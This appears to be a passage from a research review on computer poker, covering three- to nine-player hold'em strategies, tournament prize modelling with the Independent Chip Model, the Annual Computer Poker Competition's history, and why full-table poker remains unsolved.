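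Abou Risk and Szafron tested the approach in three-player limit hold'em. To their two CFR programs, PR2 and IR16, they added two-player strategies that took over once someone had folded before the flop. They prepared one for each of the six most common betting sequences, under two assumptions about the starting ranges. The first treated every hand as equally likely, and the second used expert advice to divide hands into five groups by strength. For example, if the dealer raised and the small blind reraised, they assumed the dealer had a hand from the top three groups and the small blind had one from the top group. The table shows the results in mbb/game from a tournament that included all six versions.

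| Base program | No two-player strategies added | Added, with every hand equally likely | Added, with expert ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | −47 | −21 | +8 |
| IR16 | +57 | +26 | +49 |

The expert ranges were worth 29 mbb/game to one program and 23 to the other, so the choice of assumed ranges matters. The added strategies helped PR2, the weaker program, but made IR16 worse, even though CFR has a guarantee in the two-player games and none in the three-player game. This is probably because the guarantee applied to ranges that didn't match what IR16 and its opponents held. Abou Risk and Szafron expected better results from using each base program's own ranges, but they lacked the computing time to try it.

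### The three extra seats

A six-handed solution doesn't cover hands in which any of the first three players at a nine-handed table plays. If each of them plays 15% of hands, for example, all three fold about 61% of the time. The other 39% of hands need new strategies for both the early players and everyone who responds to them.

The first player at a nine-handed table has eight opponents still to act, compared with five at a six-handed table. The chance that at least one of them holds a hand from the best 5% is about 34% with eight opponents and 23% with five. The first player therefore needs a stronger hand to raise at a nine-handed table, and opponents should treat that raise as a sign of a stronger hand.

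Players can make a reasonable guess at ranges for a nine-handed table by extending the pattern from six-handed play, where ranges also get stronger in the earlier seats. But the right range depends on how all eight opponents would respond, and any mistake in it carries over into the two-player solutions used for the rest of the hand.

### When two opponents can call

In the river example, a lone opponent has to call two thirds of the time to stop bluffs from making a profit. If there are two opponents and they call equally often, each has to call only 42% of the time.

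The two opponents' decisions also affect each other. Suppose both have the same hand, which beats a bluff but nothing else. If only one calls a bluff, that player gains 24 chips. If both call, they split a pot of 40 and gain 12 each. The second caller therefore breaks even only if 40% of the bets are bluffs, compared with 25% for a lone caller. At equilibrium a quarter of the bets are bluffs, so the second player should fold after the first one calls, even though the same hand would be good enough to call with if the first player had folded. This second call is an overcall, and it usually requires a stronger hand than a first call does.

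Each extra opponent also lowers the value of a given hand. If the opponents' hands are independent, a hand that beats 80% of one opponent's range beats two opponents 64% of the time and eight opponents only 17% of the time. A player with fewer hands worth betting for value bluffs less often at equilibrium. If the bettor in the river example has the winning hand a quarter of the time instead of half, the share of losing hands they bluff with falls from a third to a ninth.

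Hands that need another card to win can also lose value. *This is How The Pro's Play Multiway Pots…* (Robinson, 2026) uses GTO Wizard's solver to analyse a hand from a $25,000 tournament. The flop was the ace of spades, jack of hearts and ten of diamonds. Klemens Roiter held the queen and six of hearts, so any king would make a straight. One opponent bet 6,000 chips and another called, so Roiter could call 6,000 to compete for a pot that would then hold 48,000. A king would come on one of the next two cards about 16% of the time, more than the 12.5% that seemed necessary to justify a call. Roiter folded, and the solver's strategy also folds every suited queen-six. Roiter might have had to call another bet to see the last card, and an opponent with a queen would have made the same straight if a king came.

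### How often hands stay multiway

Abou Risk and Szafron counted how often players folded before the flop when three copies of the same program played each other. At least one player folded in 52% of hands with the older program Poki and in 66% to 70% with the CFR programs, so all three saw the flop in 30% to 48% of hands. That share may be lower in no-limit, because these programs played limit hold'em, where the fixed bets make it cheap to call.

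At a table with more seats, more players can call a raise. Suppose the first player raises, the big blind calls 30% of the time, and everyone else calls 8% of the time. At least two players then call in 11% of these hands at a six-handed table and 20% at a nine-handed table. These calling rates are illustrative, and the real difference is probably smaller because players call less often against a raise from the first of nine seats. But a program trained on six-handed poker could still face multiway pots more often at a full table.

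Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reasoning* that even the six-handed results may depend heavily on two-player situations. They think it is unclear how well poker programs would do if everyone took part in every round, since most players fold in the first. This is a fair criticism of the evidence from Pluribus, because its matches would include too few multiway pots to judge its play in those pots alone.

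Their program, Solly, plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which nobody drops out. Each player has hidden digits, and players bid on how many times a digit appears across all the hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can stop or bid once more. The bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid was correct and pays each one unit if it wasn't.

Solly learned by self-play on small versions of the game. In 100 hands against two experienced players at a time, it won an average of 0.17 units a hand with a standard error of 0.15, so it may have been no better than them. Dewey and colleagues also trained programs to exploit it. These won about 0.25 units a hand in the three-player game, where a successful bid earns two units, and 0.12 in the two-player game, where it earns one. Relative to the stakes, Solly was about equally exploitable in both. The programs may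 have missed larger weaknesses, and each player had only three digits, but self-play didn't fail in a game where all three players stayed involved.

### What commercial solvers do

GTO Wizard announced a subscription with multiway pre-flop solving in February 2026, according to Pitt's *Act Now. Save Up To $1,560 On An Annual GTO Wizard Ultra* (2026). In September it added a version that accounts for tournament prizes. Pitt reports that it handles nine players with stacks of up to 250 big blinds and solves most situations in one second. Previously, users often had to wait about half an hour after changing a single stack size.

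The solver allows at most three players to reach the flop. Users have complained about this in a thread on the company's feedback board, *Ultra multiway tool needs to allow for overcalls*. One says that if an early player raises and a second player calls, only the big blind can also call, and everyone in between has to fold or reraise. Another says the tool can solve only 10% of the pre-flop situations they want to study. According to a reply, the solver can simulate play after the flop with no more than three players. The company plans to add situations in which a fourth player calls.

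Leaving out overcalls can change the strategy even in hands where nobody would have made one. A player deciding whether to call a raise doesn't have to worry that two more players might call behind, and the first raiser faces fewer multiway pots. Both may then play hands they would fold in the real game.

Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI in general terms, as an agent that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning and was trained by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands. It can handle different stack sizes, fees, antes and tournament formats. But the published heads-up results don't show how much a player could gain by deviating from its nine-handed strategies. The company lists support for more players as a future addition to the benchmark.

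Other products make different compromises. Poker Academy's *GTO Postflop Solver* takes the ranges from its pre-flop strategy and solves the flop, turn and river for two players, with up to five bet sizes and three raises. Its advertised average "Nash distance" is 0.6%. Such a figure measures the error in solving the two-player game with the given ranges, so it can be small even if the ranges are wrong. Esports News UK's *GTO Strategy Launches Poker Solver With Training And Competitive Modes* describes a rival that sells a library of solved situations for tables of four to nine players, including multiway pots after the flop.

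For each hand in each seat, a solver typically gives the frequency of every action and an estimate of how much the hand will earn. With nine players, the output is an approximate strategy for a reduced game that leaves out some bets and calls and may rely on estimates of the results of later rounds. This can be very useful to a student, and is probably better than extending a six-handed strategy by guesswork. But it doesn't solve nine-handed hold'em, and it lacks the guarantee that a heads-up equilibrium gives.

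### Rake

Rake, the card room's fee, changes the right strategy as well as the profits. Suppose the room takes 5% of the final pot in the two-player river example. After a call, the pot is 32 chips and the fee is 1.6. Catching a bluff then earns 22.4 chips instead of 24, so the caller needs 26.3% of bets to be bluffs to break even, instead of 25%.

The card room's fee makes little difference on the river, but it can matter more before the flop. Many card rooms take no fee if the hand ends before the flop, which favours raising over calling because a raise may win the pot immediately. Total fees can be high at low stakes, where they took more than three quarters of what the program Patrick won.

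A strategy for a game without rake will therefore call too often in a game that has it. Antes have the opposite effect because they add money to the pot. In the feedback thread, the user who asked for overcalls says that in a tournament with antes and no rake, players in four more seats should sometimes call after a raise and a call. Leaving out overcalls is thus likely to matter more in tournaments than in games with high rake.

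### Tournament prizes and the Independent Chip Model

Tournament players receive prizes according to the order in which they go out and can't exchange their chips for money, so doubling a stack does not usually double its value. Most tournament software estimates a stack's value with the Independent Chip Model (ICM), which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. The model then removes the winner and applies the same rule to the remaining players to find the chance of finishing second, and so on for each lower place.

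Write s(i) for player i's stack, S for the total number of chips, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ for the prizes. With three prizes, player i's stack is worth

P₁ × s(i)/S + P₂ × Σ [s(j)/S × s(i)/(S − s(j))] + P₃ × Σ [s(j)/S × s(k)/(S − s(j)) × s(i)/(S − s(j) − s(k))].

The first sum covers every other player j who might win, and the second covers every pair of other players j and k who might finish first and second.

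Suppose three players have 4,500 chips each and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20, so each stack is worth $33.33. If one player folds and the other two go all-in, the values change as follows, ignoring the blinds:

| | Player who wins the hand | Player who loses it | Player who folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| After | $43.33 | $20.00 | $36.67 |
| Change | +$10.00 | −$13.33 | +$3.33 |

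A player risks $13.33 to gain $10, so they need to win 57% of the time to break even. If only chips counted, 50% would be enough. The player who folded gains $3.33 without risking anything.

The two players in the hand lose $3.33 between them, so their game is not zero-sum even though everyone else has folded. The usual two-player guarantee therefore doesn't hold, even if both starting ranges are exactly right.

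### A three-player jam-or-fold equilibrium

Near the end of a tournament, the blinds are often so large compared with the stacks that a player's best options are to go all-in or fold before the flop, which is called jam-or-fold play. *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) gives strategies for the last three players when they have 13,500 chips in total and the blinds are 300 and 600.

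Restricting the game to jam-or-fold is well supported for two players. Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen had shown that, with 8,000 chips in play and the same blinds, a player who follows the best jam-or-fold strategy gives up at most 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning. Ganzfried and Sandholm expected the restriction to work with three players too, but did not prove it.

They counted stacks in steps of 300 chips, which gives 946 ways to divide the chips among three players. They then repeated two steps:

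1. For each division of the chips, estimate what every possible next division is worth to each player, then run fictitious play on a single hand until no player can gain much by deviating.
2. Use the resulting strategies to update the value of each division.

The first estimates came from the Independent Chip Model (ICM). The calculation took 21 rounds of several hours each. It also required a table of the results for every combination of hands when three players go all-in, and this table took a month to compute on 16 processors.

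The method was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so follow-up work included a separate check. It showed that, from any starting stacks, no player could gain more than $0.0488 of the $100 prize pool by deviating. This check covers only the jam-or-fold game, and a player who could also make smaller raises might gain more.

The table compares how often players go all-in with equal stacks in the tournament and in a single cash-game hand.

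| Situation | Tournament | Cash game |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer goes all-in first | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Small blind goes all-in after the dealer folds | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Small blind calls the dealer's all-in | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Big blind calls the dealer after the small blind folds | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Big blind calls the small blind after the dealer folds | 27.3% | 46.6% |
| Big blind calls after both go all-in | 2.1% | 19.7% |

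Tournament prizes hardly affect how often a player goes all-in first, but they make players call far less. After two all-ins, the big blind in the tournament calls with almost nothing but a pair of jacks or better or a suited ace-king, while in the cash game it also calls with hands such as a pair of threes. Miltersen and Sørensen had found almost no difference between tournament and cash strategies with two players, but that result does not hold with three.

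The strategies also show why setting starting ranges by hand strength alone, as in the expert ranges of Abou Risk and Szafron's experiment, is risky. With equal stacks, after the dealer folds, the small blind in the tournament almost always goes all-in with a suited five-two but usually folds an unsuited queen-five, even though a popular ranking of starting hands places the queen-five much higher.

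Ganzfried and Sandholm also used their results to test ICM. Its estimates differed from their calculated values by $0.37 on average and by at most $2.99. The largest error came when the dealer had 300 chips, the small blind 12,300 and the big blind 900. Under ICM, the big blind is three times as likely as the dealer to win the tournament, but the model doesn't account for the big blind having to put 600 of those 900 chips into the pot immediately.

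The same method would be much harder to use with nine players, mainly because the chips can be divided in so many more ways. A nine-handed jam-or-fold hand has 86,190 decisions (510 betting situations times 169 types of starting hand), but there are about 177 million ways to divide the same chips among nine players in steps of 300, compared with 946 for three players. ICM makes it unnecessary to solve a game for each division, which helps to explain how commercial tools can handle large tournaments in seconds. However, any error in ICM's values becomes an error in the payoffs, and a solver that finds the exact equilibrium for those payoffs will not correct it.

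## Whether nine-handed poker is unsolved because it is hard or because few have studied it

Companies now sell approximate strategies for nine players, but academic researchers have mostly worked on smaller tables. The University of Alberta's poker group, which produced much of the early research, designed its first programs for full tables and only later concentrated on two players.

### Loki and Poki

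Loki was the group's main program in the late 1990s. *Using Probabilistic Knowledge and Simulation to Play Poker* (Billings, Peña and colleagues, 1999) explains Loki's decisions using a ten-player game, and notes that Texas hold'em is typically played with 8 to 10 players. Loki estimated what each opponent might hold and chose the action that earned the most against those hands, rather than looking for an equilibrium.

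After the flop, an opponent can have any of 1,081 hands. For each opponent, Loki kept a table with a weight for every hand and updated the weights whenever that opponent acted. Suppose a pair of aces has a weight of 0.7, and Loki's betting rules give a player with aces a 20% chance of calling and an 80% chance of raising. If the opponent calls, the weight of aces falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

To choose its action, Loki dealt each remaining opponent a random hand, favouring hands with high weights, and played the rest of the deal twice, once after calling and once after raising. It repeated this many times and compared the average results, counting a fold as zero. If calling gained $4 on average and raising lost $3, it called.

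This method easily handles nine opponents because each one adds only one table of weights, for a total of 9,729 weights. But the simulated players all follow betting rules that experts wrote, so the results are limited by the quality of those rules.

Billings and colleagues called Loki "a reasonably strong player", judging by its results against people on the internet. Its successor, Poki, also built a statistical model of each opponent and adapted to their habits. In *The Challenge of Poker*, Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2002) judged Poki similarly and thought world-class play would take considerably more research. According to Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, Poki played its test games on a web page and at the introductory level of an online poker server, so the results are weak evidence of how it would have done against professionals.

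### Why the group turned to two players

In 1999 Billings and colleagues thought Loki's approach could do better on average than a game-theoretic one, because it took more of the situation into account. Billings dates the group's game-theoretic work to 2002 and 2003, and the resulting programs, called PsOpti, played only heads-up.

The change probably had two causes. Loki's expert rules had become hard to improve, and the 1999 paper calls constantly upgrading them difficult and error-prone. Game theory offered a way to compute a strategy without such rules, but the available methods worked well only with two players, where a linear program can find an equilibrium of a simplified game.

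This choice shaped the group's later work. In 2005 its members developed DIVAT, a method for reducing the effect of luck on match results, and Billings tested it on two-player matches. Full-table poker thus lost researchers partly because it was hard, so the two explanations are difficult to separate completely.

### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

A yearly competition reinforced the focus on games with few players. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* describes the first one, in which five teams played heads-up limit hold'em. Poki won a multiplayer limit event in 2008, and three-player limit hold'em was added in 2009. That year, teams entered 18 programs in the heads-up events and seven in the three-player events. In 2012, the only games were still heads-up limit, heads-up no-limit and three-player limit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared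 in AI Poker Tournament*.

The organisers scored three-player limit in two ways. In the total bankroll event, they ranked programs by average winnings against every pair of opponents. In the instant run-off, they removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated the results without its matches, and repeated this until three programs remained. Winning money from weak opponents helps a program more in the total bankroll event, while the run-off rewards playing well against strong ones.

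The choice of scoring method could decide the winner. *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing Agents* (Gibson, 2014) gives the results of the 2011 run-off. With all nine programs included, Sartre3p led Alberta's program, Hyperborean, by 243 mbb/game to 204. After the two weakest were eliminated, Hyperborean led by 116 to 102, and it won the final round by 24 to −5.

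The organisers had the three programs at a table replay the same cards in all six seating orders to reduce the effect of luck. Each three-player event in 2009 took 660,000 hands. By 2014 there was also a three-player Kuhn poker event, which the University of Alberta's results page lists under total bankroll scoring.

Alberta's programs improved every year while the group worked on three-player limit poker. Gibson later played the group's five run-off entries against one another in every combination of three.

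| Year | Programs in the run-off event | Information sets in Alberta's largest simplified game | Result against the group's other entries, in mbb/game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | 155 million | −29 |
| 2010 | 5 | 266 million | −16 |
| 2011 | 9 | 5.9 billion | +4 |
| 2012 | 5 | 2.5 billion | +14 |
| 2013 | 6 | 38.8 billion | +27 |

The gains came from both bigger computers and better algorithms. In 2013, Gibson used a version of CFR that needed half as much memory, which made the largest game in the table possible.

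### Two-player strategies inside three-player programs

These programs relied heavily on many three-player hands soon becoming two-player hands. In 2009, Abou Risk and Szafron entered one program that used a single three-player strategy and another that switched to a separate two-player strategy after certain folds. The simpler program came first, and the other came second, 20 mbb/game behind.

The switching program relied on assumptions about what the two remaining players held. Gibson instead took their ranges from the three-player strategy, an approach Abou Risk and Szafron had wanted to try. In Gibson's tests, programs that switched this way won about 5 mbb/game, while the three-player strategy alone lost 9 mbb/game.

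Alberta's 2010 entries had four two-player strategies, one for each of these openings:

- The dealer folds.
- The dealer raises and the small blind folds.
- The dealer raises, the small blind reraises and the big blind folds.
- The dealer raises, the small blind calls and the big blind folds.

With only two players left, the programs could distinguish far more hands. The three-player strategy sorted hands on the flop into 900 groups, compared with 60,000 for the two-player strategies. On the turn, it used 100 groups, compared with 180,000.

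A separately computed strategy may not fit the play that led up to it. For 2012, Gibson therefore solved the whole game at once but used much finer groups for the most important situations. To find those situations, Gibson used records of the previous year's matches, multiplying how often the program had faced each betting sequence by the size of the pot. A sequence counted as important if the result was above 0.01 chips, which for a 60-chip pot meant coming up more than once in 6,000 hands. Only 0.023% of betting sequences qualified, and the resulting program won both events.

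A program for nine-handed poker could use the same idea, since most players fold early. But nine players can leave 36 possible pairs in the hand, compared with only three in a three-player game, and each pair can arise from many more betting sequences.

### A proposal for six players

In 2015 the organisers considered replacing three-player limit with six-player no-limit. Ganzfried argued in *Proposal for 6-player no-limit Texas Hold'em event at 2016 ACPC* (posted as sganzfri, 2015) that strong six-player programs would require significant new algorithms. In the same discussion, Noam Brown said that Carnegie Mellon's team would enter, and Matej Moravčík and Martin Schmid said that their Prague team almost certainly would. The idea had capable supporters, since members of these teams went on to build Libratus, Pluribus and DeepStack.

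Burch (2015), in *ACPC*, wanted at least four teams to commit and described processor time as the competition's biggest constraint. If each program were allowed seven seconds a hand, a six-player hand might take 42 seconds. At that speed, an event as long as the 2009 one would take a single machine 321 days. Ganzfried thought two seconds per program would be enough because programs fold so often at a six-player table, which would cut the time to 92 days. The organisers could also divide the matches among several machines.

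They would also have had to give up replaying each deal in every seating order. Three players can sit in 6 orders, six players in 720 and nine in 362,880. Replaying a single nine-player deal in every order would take more than half as many hands as a whole three-player event did in 2009. Rotating the players through the nine seats would take only nine hands per deal, but each player would always have the same neighbours.

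The competition moved towards fewer players instead. Waugh (2015) reported in *Call for Participlation* that the steering committee thought both limit events had "stagnated" and were not meeting their scientific goals. The organisers would run them in 2016 only if at least six teams were interested, but heads-up no-limit and three-player Kuhn would go ahead. Waugh (2016) then announced in *ACPC 2017* that only heads-up no-limit would remain.

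Since Alberta's three-player programs had improved every year up to 2013, better play was still possible. The committee may have meant that the events no longer produced new ideas or attracted enough teams.

### The record by number of players

The table summarises the main work on each size of game.

| Players | Work | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cepheus, DeepStack and Libratus, 2015–2017 | An essentially solved limit game and wins against professionals at no-limit |
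| 3 | Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008 | A near-equilibrium for tournament hands in which players go all-in or fold |
| 3 | Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010, and Gibson, 2014 | Self-play programs that won limit hold'em competitions |
| 3 | MacQueen and Wright, 2023 | A partial explanation of why self-play works, tested on Leduc poker |
| 3 | Ganzfried, 2025 and 2026 | Exact equilibria of four-card Kuhn poker and close approximations for larger decks |
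| 3–6 | Li and Huang, 2026 | A way to prevent harmful changes to a strategy during play, tested on Kuhn and Leduc poker |
| 6 | Brown and Sandholm, 2019 | A no-limit program that beat professionals |
| Up to 9 | Commercial solvers, 2026 | Approximate strategies without a published deviation gain |
| Up to 10 | Loki and Poki, 1997–2002 | Opponent modelling and simulation at full tables |

None of the academic work after 2010 in the table involves nine or ten players. The table covers only prominent projects, so smaller studies of full tables may exist.

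### Reasons for the gap

The lack of an agreed goal may have discouraged some researchers, but it doesn't explain why so little research has gone beyond six players. Gibson wrote that with more than two players it is unclear what would make a strategy optimal, or "whether such a notion even exists". Despite this problem, Alberta researchers worked on three-player programs, and Brown and Sandholm built a six-player one.

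Researchers also lack standard opponents. Poki was the only suitable program Abou Risk and Szafron had for testing their three-player programs, so they added opponents that ignored their cards. Anyone starting on nine-player hold'em would have a similar problem. The shortage is partly a result of neglect, since people who work on a game usually produce opponents for it. Small test games are easier to find, because the rules of Kuhn poker extend to nine players with a ten-card deck.

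Testing poker programs is expensive even with two players. In the 2017 heads-up competition, the top two programs in the bankroll event scored 329.7 and 327.1, with margins of error of about 11. Waugh announced the scores in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* and judged it too costly to clarify one of the bankroll results. Matches against humans are harder to arrange. Dewey and colleagues tested their Liar's Poker program against seven expert players over three months, but only 100 of the hands had three players. A nine-player match with one program would need eight professionals at the table at once.

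The success of Pluribus probably made nine-player research less attractive. Brown and Sandholm described multiplayer poker as the "main remaining milestone" and six-player no-limit as the most common form of the game. After 2019, beating professionals at nine seats might have seemed like repeating an old result. But this can't explain the earlier lack of research, since the competition had already dropped three-player hold'em by 2017.

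Researchers may have studied nine-player poker more than the published record suggests, because companies that sell strategies have little reason to reveal how they compute them. Still, no company is likely to be hiding a full solution. GTO Wizard allows at most three players on the flop, a limit that a company with a full solution would not need.

Fear of helping cheats has had a smaller effect. It led Brown and Sandholm to withhold the code for Pluribus, so a team that wanted to extend it to nine players would first have to rebuild it from their pseudocode. But the same fear applies to heads-up and six-player poker, and researchers studied those anyway.

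### How much neglect can explain

Neglect is a good explanation for why no program has played a nine-player match against professionals. Pluribus was cheap to train, and its main methods can run with more players, although they would need more computation and possibly coarser groups of hands. No theorem suggests that a nine-player version would play badly. A team would mostly need time, money to pay the professionals and a reason to do it.

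Lack of study is a weaker explanation for the difficulty of finding exact solutions. No known exact algorithm has solved three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. That game is tiny, so neither the size of hold'em nor the cost of hiring professionals can explain the failure.

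Few people have worked on solving these small poker games exactly, and more attention might help. A better formulation has already cut the solving time for the four-card version from more than a day to about a second. But theorists have studied the general problem of finding an equilibrium with three or more players for decades, and their results suggest that no fast general method exists. Poker could still be easier than the general case.

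Heads-up no-limit hold'em was the one game the competition kept in 2017. Programs for it have since become much stronger, but nobody has solved it. More research on nine-player no-limit would probably also produce stronger programs, but it is much less likely to produce a solution, because the game is larger and CFR's convergence guarantee does not extend to it.
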